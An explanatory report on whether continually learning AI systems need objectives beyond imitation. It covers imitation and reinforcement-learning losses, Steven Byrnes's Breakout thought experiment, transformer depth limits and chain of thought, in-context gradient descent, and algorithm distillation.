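# Do general, continually learning AI systems need learning objectives other than imitation?

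## What imitation and continual learning mean, and what is disputed

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Systems such as Claude and GPT start out as language models. Their developers train them on trillions of tokens of text written by people, adjusting the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's output, until the network predicts that text well. Later stages of training add other signals, such as rewards for correct answers. The developers then usually stop changing the weights and deploy the model.

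A model in this condition does not learn from its work as an employee would. The 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives an everyday example in which someone explains a topic to a model, returns to it in a new conversation, and finds that nothing has carried over unless the system wrote itself notes. Researchers disagree about what it would take to change this. Some blame the way the models first learned, arguing that a system that copies people cannot go on to build knowledge that no person ever showed it. Others think copying is a good start and that models lack a way to store lessons. Part of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "imitation" and "learning" to mean several different things.

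### Copying a demonstrator, maximising a reward

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning both train a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a chess program, the situation is the board position and the action is a move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ means the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$.

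Imitation learning needs a demonstrator (a person, a program or another model) and a record of what the demonstrator did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write the objective as a loss that training makes as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took in situation $s_i$. A term gets smaller as the probability the policy gave that action rises. It is about 4.6 for a probability of 1%, 0.7 for 50%, and 0.1 for 90%. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this "log loss" is also the basis of language modelling. They stress that the demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad. The formula does not depend on whether an action worked.

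Reinforcement learning (RL) has no demonstrator. The policy acts, the environment or a grader returns a reward $r_h$ after each step $h$, and training raises the expected total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the task. The $\pi$ above the expectation sign means that the average is over situations and actions that the policy itself produces, whereas the imitation loss is averaged over recorded situations and actions from someone else. Training on situations the model itself reached is usually called "on-policy".

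The update rules look more alike than the objectives do. According to *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), most on-policy algorithms use a weighted version of the same log probability term. They raise the log probability of an action the model tried in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out, or lower it if the action turned out worse.

A toy case shows the objectives pulling apart. Suppose a corridor forks. The left branch pays 1, the right branch pays 0, and the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time. Let $p$ be the probability that the trained policy goes left. With plenty of records, the average imitation loss is

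$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest, at 0.61, when $p = 0.7$. Pushing $p$ up to 0.9 raises the loss to 0.76, and as $p$ approaches 1 the loss grows without limit, because the record is full of right turns to which the policy now gives almost no probability. The expected reward, on the other hand, is just $p$, so RL pushes $p$ to 1. The policy that earns the most is the one the imitation loss rates worst among all those that favour the left. And small differences compound: over ten such forks in a row the imitator takes the better branch every time in about 3% of runs, the reward maximiser in all of them.

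The gap closes if the demonstrator is perfect, since both objectives then lead to $p = 1$. A user can also close it by always taking the imitator's most probable action instead of sampling, which gives a left turn every time. This works here only because the demonstrator is right more often than wrong.

The fork example also makes RL look easier than it often is. A learner has to try going left before it can find out that left is rewarded. With two branches it will soon do so, but if a task gives a reward only after a thousand correct tokens, a learner starting from random weights may never receive one. Foster and colleagues count avoiding this search among imitation's main attractions. Often there is no reward to find. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a web form that appears to go through while the agent gets no sign of whether it filled in each field correctly.

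### What people call imitation

The standard case of imitation is training a model to copy human text. The demonstrators are the writers, the record is complete before training starts, and the model never sees what would have followed a token it chose itself. A known weakness of this setup is that a small mistake can put the model in a situation the demonstrators never encountered. The record has no examples of what to do there, so further mistakes become more likely.

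Copying a teacher's corrections is a remedy for that. In DAgger, an algorithm that Foster and colleagues analyse, the learner acts, and an expert then states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains on those answers, so it learns from situations it reached itself, but it is still trained to copy the expert. If the expert at the fork has the same habits as before, the learner still settles on going left 70% of the time.

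A model can also copy its own best outputs. It makes many attempts, a filter selects the good ones, and the model trains on those with the ordinary imitation loss. Zhang and colleagues describe researchers who have language models write out the reasoning behind correct answers and then train the models on that reasoning. At the fork, a policy that turns left with probability $p = 0.7$ would make a thousand attempts and keep the 700 or so that were rewarded. All of those are left turns, so the log loss now has its minimum at $p = 1$. The formula is the same as before, but the outcome is the one RL would have reached, so many people class such filtered self-training as a kind of RL.

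The filter need not be perfect. Say it keeps 90% of the left turns and mistakenly keeps 10% of the right turns. One round of copying then takes the policy from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

which is 95% from a start of 70%, and over 99% after a second round. Take the filter away, and a model that trains on everything it produces stays at 70% on average, however long it goes on. All of the improvement comes from the filter.

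Self-distillation is another variant, in which the demonstrator is the same model with extra information in its input, such as a worked example. The model is trained to give the same output without that information. If a hint raises the model's probability of "left" from 70% to 95%, copying the hinted version trains the model to give "left" a 95% probability without the hint. Sometimes the purpose is to preserve old behaviour. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares ways of updating one small model. In its self-distillation runs, the teacher is the model as it stood at the end of the previous stage. Copying that teacher keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour while new training changes it.

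Knowing that a system was trained by imitation therefore tells us little unless we also know how its targets were chosen. In each of these variants, the loss is a logarithm of a probability, and the new information comes from the writers, the expert, the filter or the hint rather than from the loss. On the other side of the debate, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, calls imitation RL with a very short horizon, in which each episode is one token long and the reward is the accuracy of the guess. That is a fair description of the mechanics, but a reward for matching the demonstrator still has its optimum at 70% left, so the two objectives still lead to different behavior at the fork.

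### Predicting what the world will do

One more kind of training uses the same logarithm and is neither imitation nor RL. The model receives a situation and an action, and learns to predict what happens next:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The target $s'_i$ is the environment's response, which no demonstrator chose and no grader scored. Zhang and colleagues build such a training set by returning to each situation in an expert's record, letting the model try actions the expert did not take, and saving the results. For instance, an agent learning to book flights enters an invalid date and trains on the text of the resulting error message. The agent then trains on the expert's actions in the usual way. Across eight environments, training in this order beat imitation alone. The environment's responses evidently contained information that the demonstrations lacked,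 although the final stage, which determines how the agent acts, was still imitation.

Other groups train a whole model for this purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a "language world model" that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's action. For example, given a Python script that will exhaust the computer's memory, the model has to predict the resulting error report. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* trains a single network both to act and to predict, with an RL loss on the agent's action tokens and a separate prediction loss on the tokens that come back from the environment.

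A perfect predictor at the fork would output "1" after a left turn and "0" after a right turn, but this output doesn't select a branch. Turning the prediction into behaviour requires a goal and a procedure for choosing actions that serve it.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, relies heavily on this distinction in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argues that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his account, the next token is an action, because it is something for the model to say, and not the world's response to an action. As a statement about the training objective, this seems right for text in which the model will later take the writer's role. It fits text in general less well, because people also write down what happened. A programming forum may show a command followed by the computer's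 output, and a laboratory report gives the procedure followed by the measurement. A network that learns to continue such text is partly learning to predict the world, or at least the parts that someone chose to record, but the text does not show it the results of its own actions.

### Continual learning, and three places to store a lesson

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* uses "continual learning" to mean a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists. For decades, most research under this name dealt with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network's performance on earlier tasks collapses when it is trained on a new one. The essay argues that size and broad pretraining have made forgetting much milder, though they have not removed it, and that the larger gap is now in cumulative learning, in which lessons build on earlier lessons. For example, a mathematician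 who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better for it. Language models are weakest at this kind of learning. Sutton, Patel and the others disagree about it, not about whether a computer can store a new fact.

A system has to store what it learns somewhere until it uses it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for language-model agents as using experience and feedback to update the model's parameters, the persistent state that the surrounding software keeps, or both. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* sorts methods by whether they change the context, the parameters or an external memory. This report treats the context, stored notes and the weights as the three places where a system can store what it learns.

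A model's context is the text in its input. A model with frozen weights can adapt to examples or corrections in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. The simplest design keeps the entire history in the context, and *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses it as a baseline for frontier models. This design stops working when the history no longer fits in the input, and the model loses what it learned once the history is removed.

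Notes outlast the conversation. Another system in *Continual Learning Bench* gives the model a notepad, which the model revises at every turn and the software puts at the start of the next input. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies a coding agent that repairs programs, turns the feedback into a written skill, and retrieves the skill when a similar fault comes up, while the underlying model stays frozen. Someone or something must decide when each note applies. For example, a repair rule from bugs at the boundaries of a range may end up in the prompt for a bug about sorting order. A note affects the model only when it is put back into the context, and it doesn't change the network that reads it.

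A lesson stored in the network's weights takes up no room in the input, and it can change how the model handles situations that no written note covers. But changing the weights can damage what the network had already learned. There are also intermediate designs, such as a method in the comparison that leaves the main network unchanged and trains a small attachment for each new body of material.

Where a system stores what it learns is a separate choice from the objective it learns with, though arguments about continual learning often conflate the two. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) separates them by classifying methods according to when a capability changes, where the system stores it, and how the update works. Weights can be updated by imitation, by reward or by predicting the next observation, and notes can record what an expert did or what the agent learned by failing.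 *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested eight methods on the same model and found none that was best at everything. Methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but then did badly on later ones. Self-distillation accumulated knowledge steadily but was slow to replace outdated facts. RL handled changed facts best but did worse when the reward was noisy. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so these differences may not hold for larger models.

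A long task is also different from a long course of learning. An agent may run five hundred commands to track down one bug and be no better at the next. This is a long task, so $H$ is large, but nothing the agent learns needs to last after the task ends. If an agent instead fixes five hundred bugs and gets better at later ones because of what it learned from earlier ones, it has gone through a long course of learning, even if no bug took more than a minute. *Continual Learning Exam* accordingly uses separate indices to count assignments and learning updates. Some tasks involve both because they are so long and unfamiliar that the agent has to learn the subject along the way, as a doctoral student does. Success at long tasks is therefore some evidence about continual learning, but only if the task required knowledge the model did not already have.

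### Three questions

A network trained by imitation and then frozen can store new lessons only in its context and notes, and whether it can keep learning this way is disputed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says it cannot, because a frozen network's activations cannot reproduce what millions of weight updates do to a system that is really learning. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, thinks it is plausible that it can, since models already adapt within their context and might do the same over much longer ones. Even if Byrnes is right, that would not yet count against imitation in particular, because a network trained by RL and then frozen has the same limit. Judging imitation itself requires comparing frozen networks with different training histories.

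Patel and Sutton disagree about whether imitation can be the objective when a model's weights keep changing. Patel tentatively says it can, suggesting that a model could call its own fine-tuning as a tool, with RL teaching it when to do so. In Patel's interview, Sutton says it cannot, because a system that learns from ordinary life needs some way to tell which action was right, and imitation does not supply one. The answer largely depends on what counts as imitation. If training on a model's own filtered outputs counts, it is easy to say yes, but the filter then serves the purpose that Sutton assigns to reward.

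Sutton says a general system could do without imitation altogether, and that learning from experience alone is the approach that will scale. Patel expects such a system eventually, but does not expect the first general system to work this way, because RL could not have taught today's models competition mathematics without human text to start from. They may be answering slightly different questions. A general system that had never imitated anyone would prove that imitation is unnecessary, but imitating first could still be the quicker and cheaper way to build a general system.

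## A transformer that copies a game-playing learner

Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, made his case in a March 2026 essay. The essay centres on a thought experiment with two programs and the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks.

The first program is a Deep Q-network, or DQN, a kind of reinforcement learner that dates from 2013. It starts with random weights and plays badly. For each situation $s$ and move $a$, the network outputs $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the points that will follow. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, sees what happens, and changes its weights so that the estimate shifts towards

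$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the number of points just scored, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes later points count for less. Suppose the estimate was 5.0, the move scored one point, and the best estimate in the next situation is 4.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is about 5.46, so the program raises its estimate. This is called temporal difference (TD) learning because the program uses each estimate to correct the one before it, and it does so without being shown examples of good play.

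The second program is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It learns to predict each next move in a record of the DQN improving from random play over a million iterations. The experimenter then freezes its weights and lets it play, always taking the move it rates most probable, to test whether it keeps improving as the DQN would have.

Byrnes thinks not. He grants that imitation can capture how a learner behaves at a given stage. In his human example, a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory. But it can't imitate the process that changes Joe during that month, or at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field absent from the training data. In Breakout, the record might end before the DQN discovers that a tunnel along one side of the wall lets the ball bounce around behind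 the bricks. A DQN left running might find the tunnel later, but Byrnes predicts that the frozen transformer would not find anything like it, even over ten million more moves, all kept in its context.

### What Byrnes counts as real learning

Byrnes's examples of "real" continual learning are DQN, the board-game program AlphaZero, and the human brain. Each has one rule for choosing its next action and another for permanently changing its parameters, and each becomes more competent the longer it runs. These systems gain new ways of thinking and acting, whereas a notepad only stores information. They can go from random weights to expertise, with later learning building on earlier learning. They also work out things that nothing in their environment shows them, as people did when they invented language and mathematics.

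Byrnes illustrates the scale he has in mind by imagining a "country of geniuses" sealed in a data centre for a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in. Whoever opened it would find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doubts that language models with frozen weights could produce these, no matter how long their contexts were, and he also uses a thought experiment about linear algebra to support this view.

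One commenter described an agent that records a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up when asked, and asked why this was not continual learning. Byrnes did not mind what anyone called it, but said he meant something else. He asked the commenter to imagine Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, who has a database of a thousand textbooks and the job of inventing a cheaper laser range-finder. Grog looks up a safety rule for pulsed lasers but does not know what a laser is, and would need years of study first.

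This is a good argument that looking things up cannot replace understanding them. It applies less well to a model that works through all thousand textbooks in its context, because that is more like studying than consulting a database. Another commenter raised this objection, asking why an enormous context could not hold a simulation of the learning process itself. Byrnes pointed to the Breakout argument in reply.

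### An ideal imitator would keep improving

Byrnes begins that argument with a concession: a perfect imitator would keep improving just as the DQN does. His perfect imitator is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that no real computer can run. It considers every possible program as an explanation of the data and gives a program of $|p|$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-|p|}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The probability it assigns to a record of moves $x$ is

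$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}\, P_p(x)$$

where $P_p(x)$ is the probability that program $p$ gives to those moves. One of the programs in the sum is the DQN itself, learning rule included. If that program is $K$ bits long, $M(x)$ must be at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that the DQN's own program gives to the record. Taking logarithms, the total loss of the ideal imitator exceeds that of the DQN's own program by at most $K$ bits, no matter how long the record is. If $K$ is a million, this comes to at most a tenth of a bit per move over ten million moves, and the average shrinks as the record grows. The imitator ends up running the DQN's program, weight updates and all, and so it would go on to find the tunnel.

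The loss in this calculation is the same log loss that trains language models, so the imitation objective does not by itself stop a copy from learning the way its demonstrator did. Byrnes thinks the obstacle is the set of candidates available to training. Solomonoff induction considers all computable algorithms, while training a transformer considers only the functions that one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network's layers) can compute. Training picks out the function closest to the DQN's behaviour, but Byrnes sees no reason to expect any function in the set to behave like a different learning algorithm, with its own architecture and update rule, that has been running for millions of steps.

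A commenter suggested that in-context learning may approximate Bayesian inference, which is a fully general way to learn. Byrnes answered that Bayesian inference is only as good as its set of hypotheses, and that the true hypothesis is far outside the transformer's set.

Byrnes also thinks that developers cannot practically search for the right algorithm. Running one large learning algorithm takes a lot of compute, and the search would require running a huge number of them in parallel. He estimates that even ambitious published searches cover a space of only about 100 bits, far less than the information in a learning algorithm's source code. He concludes that the only practical way to know what such an algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run those steps, with code that actually changes the weights. A system that does this, he says, is learning by that algorithm and no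 longer by imitation.

### A forward pass has a fixed number of steps

So far the claim about what a forward pass cannot do rests largely on intuition. A commenter gave a more exact reason, based on how transformers are built.

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect numbers from earlier positions. Results only move upwards, so layer 60 can use what layer 59 computed at any earlier position, but layer 5 cannot use anything that layer 60 computed. The number of layers therefore limits the length of any chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. A longer context allows more calculations in parallel but does not allow a longer chain.

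The DQN made a million weight updates, each starting from the weights that the last one left. If each layer of a 100-layer transformer could compute a whole update, one forward pass would compute 100 of them, or 0.01%.

This arithmetic assumes that no shortcut exists. Adding a million numbers one after another takes almost a million steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only 20 rounds. Complexity theorists study which problems allow such shortcuts, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys their results about transformers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic arithmetic precision that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Constant-depth circuits can solve these problems with a reasonable number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 if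 more than half its inputs are 1).

Finding a path through a graph is probably outside this class. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives theoretical evidence that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly determine whether two points in a graph are connected. Widening the layers helps little, because according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. Adding layers helps much more, since a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can solve the problem.

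These results support the commenter's point but don't quite prove it. Nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, although most theorists believe it is. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit while the depth stays fixed, so they don't establish what a particular 100-layer network can do with inputs of a particular size. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to the result of a million DQN updates either, but no shortcut is known, and people get the result by running the updates.

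### Writing the steps down

A transformer can send results from its later layers back to its first layer only by writing a token, which becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Language models do this when they write out their reasoning before answering, which is known as chain of thought. In terms of the number of steps alone, written reasoning removes the depth limit. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens performs a million layer steps in sequence. If a DQN update takes ten layers, a million updates would need 100,000 tokens.

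Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show the difference in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They trained small transformers to read a list of rearrangements of five objects and work out the combined result. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time in most runs, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Other models received the running result after each rearrangement as an extra label during training, but could not write the results down and read them back, and they did not solve the task well either. Only the models that wrote out the running results solved it well. All of these models learned by copying supplied answers, so the difference in performance came from whether each intermediate result went back into the input.

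How much power the model gains depends on how much it writes. The results in the table below assume a fixed number of layers, and arithmetic precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length $n$. They come from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta unless the table names another source.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
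| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Includes the five-object problem (Li and colleagues) |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

A DQN is a polynomial-time algorithm, so by the fourth row some transformer could carry it out by writing tokens. It would need an enormous number of them, because each token carries so little information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits from the last layer back to the first, so 10,000 tokens carry at most 170,000 bits. A DQN with a million 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits. Writing those weights out once would take about 940,000 tokens, and every update changes them.

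A transformer would not have to write out all the weights each time, because later passes can read activations stored by earlier ones. But any result from the top layer that needs further work from layer 1 must be output as tokens. In the general proof by Li and colleagues, the transformer uses one token for each logic gate of the computation it carries out. Even at one token per weight per update, which is far fewer, a million updates to a million weights would take a trillion tokens. This estimate is for one method, and a cleverer one might need far fewer tokens.

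Byrnes anticipated the reply about written reasoning, and says in a footnote that replacing the single forward pass with 10,000 passes of chain of thought would change nothing in the essay. The theory gives more support to the claim that copying the learner would take a lot of computation than to the claim that it is impossible. It also leaves open whether training would find the right procedure. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that proving a transformer could use intermediate steps to solve a problem does not prove that it can learn to.

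### Activations in place of weights

Several commenters asked why learning should require changing the weights. A network's activations depend on everything in its context, so stored activations might serve the same purpose as changed weights. One commenter found this especially plausible for a big network replicating a much smaller one.

There is a worked-out case of this. As von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed, a single attention layer can do the work of one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the error. Suppose the task is to learn a rule $y = wx$ from $N$ examples in the context. Gradient descent that starts from $w = 0$ and takes one step of size $\eta$ will predict, for a new input $x$,

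$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x)$$

A simplified form of attention computes exactly this kind of sum. It compares the new input with each stored input and adds up the stored values, giving more weight to values whose inputs better match the new one.

With two examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the correct $w$ is 2. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first layer reaches $w = 1$, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75. The transformer's own weights stay fixed. Each layer subtracts from the stored answers the part that its change to $w$ accounts for, and the next layer works on the remainder. The answers 2 and 4 become 1 and 2 after the first layer, then 0.5 and 1 after the second.

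Von Oswald and colleagues first worked out such weights by hand, then trained single-layer transformers on regression problems and found that training arrived at nearly the same weights. Five-layer transformers did better than five steps of plain gradient descent, and behaved like an improved version of it that also transforms the inputs. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method instead of gradient descent. Such a method takes the curvature of the loss into account and generally needs fewer steps. A forward pass can therefore fit in more learning than one gradient step per layer. But linear regression is an easy case because a short calculation can reach its exact solution, and nobody has a comparable formula for a DQN's weights after a million updates.

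Byrnes himself cites von Oswald's work as evidence that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. He accepts that future language models might reproduce what his sealed geniuses would do in one minute. But people learn very little in a minute, so this would not tell us much about whether the models could reproduce what the geniuses would do in a hundred years.

A commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out a transformer doing eight hours of expert programming, which involves some learning about an unfamiliar code base. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do that work without learning anything, by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but this reply makes his view hard to test on human tasks, even long ones, because a critic can attribute almost any success to earlier reading.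 Breakout is a better test because an experimenter can cut off the learner's record at a chosen level of skill and see whether the transformer goes past it.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied a small version of Byrnes's experiment in which the copy does continue the process. Their demonstrator was gradient descent on a regression problem with many weights, and the record contained all the weights after each step. They proved that a one-layer transformer that answers directly can do no better than a single gradient step. When they trained it to copy the recorded steps one by one, it learned the update rule. It could then apply the rule to its own outputs for more steps than the training records contained, and its estimate kept improving. They also proved that the total error accumulated over these steps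 stays small.

This transformer imitates a learning process and continues it past the end of the demonstration, which counts against the most general form of Byrnes's claim. But the task is much easier than copying a learner that plays Breakout. Each "token" in this setup is a complete list of weights, so the 17-bit limit does not apply, and the update rule fits into a single layer. The transformer also receives the learner's weights directly, whereas the one in Byrnes's experiment receives only moves and would have to infer the weights behind them. The extra steps only bring it closer to a solution that the examples already determine, which is a smaller achievement than finding a strategy the demonstrator never used. Other researchers have trained transformers on records of reinforcement learners improving at games and similar tasks, a method called algorithm distillation, but Byrnes disputes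 their results.

Some commenters proposed changing the architecture. In a recurrent network, the activations from one step feed into the next, so the chain of calculations grows with the length of the input, and each link can carry far more than 17 bits. Looped transformers are an intermediate design that sends activations through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

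Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its internal state could in principle imitate another algorithm's billion weights and all the updates to them, but he strongly doubts that this would ever happen in practice. He thinks training would not find such a network, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the original algorithm, though he gives no proof. One commenter tried a toy version, training a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. The method it imitated only needs to keep a count and an average for each machine, so the network's success is little evidence that one could imitate a million changing weights.

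### Is the problem imitation, or freezing?

The DQN, like any network trained by RL, would also stop improving if the experimenter froze it after its millionth update. Byrnes originally compared a frozen imitator with a reinforcement learner that is still updating its weights, so the two differ in whether they are still being trained as well as in their training objective.

The commenter who raised the depth limit made a similar objection, writing that the limit holds however the weights were chosen, whether by imitation, RL or any other means, so the argument is really about transformers. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Wang and colleagues constructed a 15-layer transformer that estimates how much reward a given policy would earn, with each layer performing one TD update on all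 the experience in the context. Over 300 random problems, its estimates improved as the context grew, though its weights stayed fixed. They then trained transformers by TD learning, with no learning algorithm to copy, and this produced weights of the same kind. A longer context gives each update more data, but the 15-layer transformer still performs only 15 updates.

Byrnes accepts that his reasoning applies to more than imitation. In the comments, he distinguished the claim that a system cannot learn continual learning by imitation from the stronger claim that no prior training can teach it, including RL on tasks with checkable answers. He wrote that his conclusion about having to run the updates supports the stronger claim. The Breakout experiment is therefore incomplete as an argument against imitation in particular.

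Byrnes says his essay does not imply that language models are dumb or that they cannot scale to superintelligence, and he takes no position on whether today's best models get most of their ability from imitation. The essay also does not cover systems that train on their own outputs. He would count these as real continual learners because code keeps changing their weights, but he doubts that such a closed loop would get far.

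The objective starts to matter once the weights can change. The page *dynamic evaluation* describes a technique, introduced for recurrent networks in 2010, in which a model predicts the next piece of text, then immediately takes a gradient step on the actual text. The objective is still prediction, but the model keeps learning while in use. A Breakout transformer trained this way could match the DQN at new levels of skill for as long as the DQN kept playing (top right of this table).

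| | Weights frozen after a million iterations | Weights still changing |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The transformer can copy the stages of play in its record | The transformer can keep up with a DQN that is still learning |
| Reinforcement learning | The DQN stays at the level it has reached | The DQN can go on improving by itself |

If the DQN is switched off, the transformer that replaces it has only its own moves to copy. Copying all of them leaves its play unchanged on average, just as the policy at the fork stayed at 70% when it trained on everything it did. The transformer could keep learning to predict the screen and the score, but to play better it would still need something that favoured moves leading to higher scores, which a DQN left running gets from the reward.

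Another commenter argued that imitation could supply this too, if the system copies a way of learning. In this proposal, an outer round of training adjusts the system until it behaves as its demonstrator does over long periods, including how the demonstrator improves. In use, the system changes its own weights by the update rule that the outer training selected. The commenter saw no reason in principle why this should be impractical. Byrnes agreed that it could work in principle if someone had already written down a family of continual learning algorithms that included the demonstrator's. Imitation would then only have to select the right one. If the demonstrator were a DQN, the selected rule would be TD learning on the game's score, so the system would use a reward to learn anything that the DQN had not already shown it.

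## Transformers trained on records of other agents learning

More than three years before Byrnes described his Breakout experiment, Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar one on much simpler games. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), they recorded reinforcement learners as they improved and trained a transformer to predict the learners' moves, a method they called algorithm distillation. They then froze the transformer and gave it tasks that were not in the records, and its scores rose from one attempt to the next. They were aiming for in-context reinforcement learning, which *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines as a model with fixed parameters using its history of interaction to work out the task and choose better actions.

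### Recording the learners and copying them

To make the records, Laskin and colleagues trained a new learner on each of many related tasks until it had mastered its task, and saved every observation, action and reward in order. For their grid games, they collected 2,000 of these histories with A3C, a method in which many agents (here 100) play in parallel and update one shared network. For Watermaze, where the agent sees a three-dimensional pool as pixel images and must find a hidden platform, they collected 4,000 with a version of DQN.

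They then trained a transformer on stretches of these histories with the ordinary imitation loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action the source learner took, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before it, including rewards. The transformer receives the rewards only as input. This differs from copying a skilled player because the history spans several episodes (attempts at the task). The source learner kept improving, so its next action tended to be slightly better than those in the history, and a transformer that predicts that action accurately has to predict the improvement too.

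In use, the transformer's weights stay fixed and its context starts empty. The transformer chooses an action, the environment responds, and the software adds the new observation, action and reward to the context, dropping the oldest entries once the context is full.

Dark Room, the simplest game, is a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal square. The agent starts in the centre, observes only its own coordinates, and has 20 steps per episode. Dark Key-to-Door adds an invisible key that the agent must find before an invisible door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer improved in context on all the games. Its final performance matched that of RL², a method that trains a network by RL to adapt to new tasks, on the grid games and came within 13% of it on Watermaze. A second transformer, trained only on records of experts that had finished learning, mostly failed to improve.

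The transformer also learned in fewer steps than its source, in large part because of how Laskin and colleagues prepared the data. Each A3C record shows one agent improving with the help of experience from 99 others. In a test with a single agent, they kept only every tenth episode, cutting 2,000 episodes to 200. The transformer learned to improve at this faster pace, though the source still performed slightly better in the end.

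### Inferring the task from the history

Copying actions can produce this behaviour because the imitation loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the records, just as the imitator at the fork settled on 70%. Write $c$ for the context, including the current observation. The ideal copy takes each action with probability $P(a \mid c)$, the share of such contexts in which the source learner took it. The context doesn't name the task $M$ it came from, so this share is an average over tasks:

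$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid c)\, P(a \mid c, M)$$

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each task:

$$P(M \mid c) = \frac{\rho(M)\,P(c \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} \rho(M')\,P(c \mid M')}$$

where $\rho(M)$ is how common the task is in training and $P(c \mid M)$ is how likely the source learner was to produce this context in that task. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, give this derivation. It means that the ideal copy behaves as if it first worked out which task it was probably facing and then did what the source learner would do there. Nobody has to program the inference, since it follows from matching the frequencies.

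The sum over tasks matters only because the copy has less information than the source learner had. The source learner isn't told its task either, so if the context held all of the source learner's experience, its next action would depend only on that context, and the formula would reduce to the learner's own rule. But an A3C record leaves out the experience of the other 99 agents, and the context covers only the last few episodes of the record, so the copy has to infer what the source had learned by then.

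Predicting the result of the updates is much easier than performing them. The transformers in these experiments had four layers, too few to perform thousands of successive updates in one forward pass. But they could store in their weights how to behave in each kind of task, and use the context to identify the kind. The derivation also applies only to contexts and tasks like those in the records.

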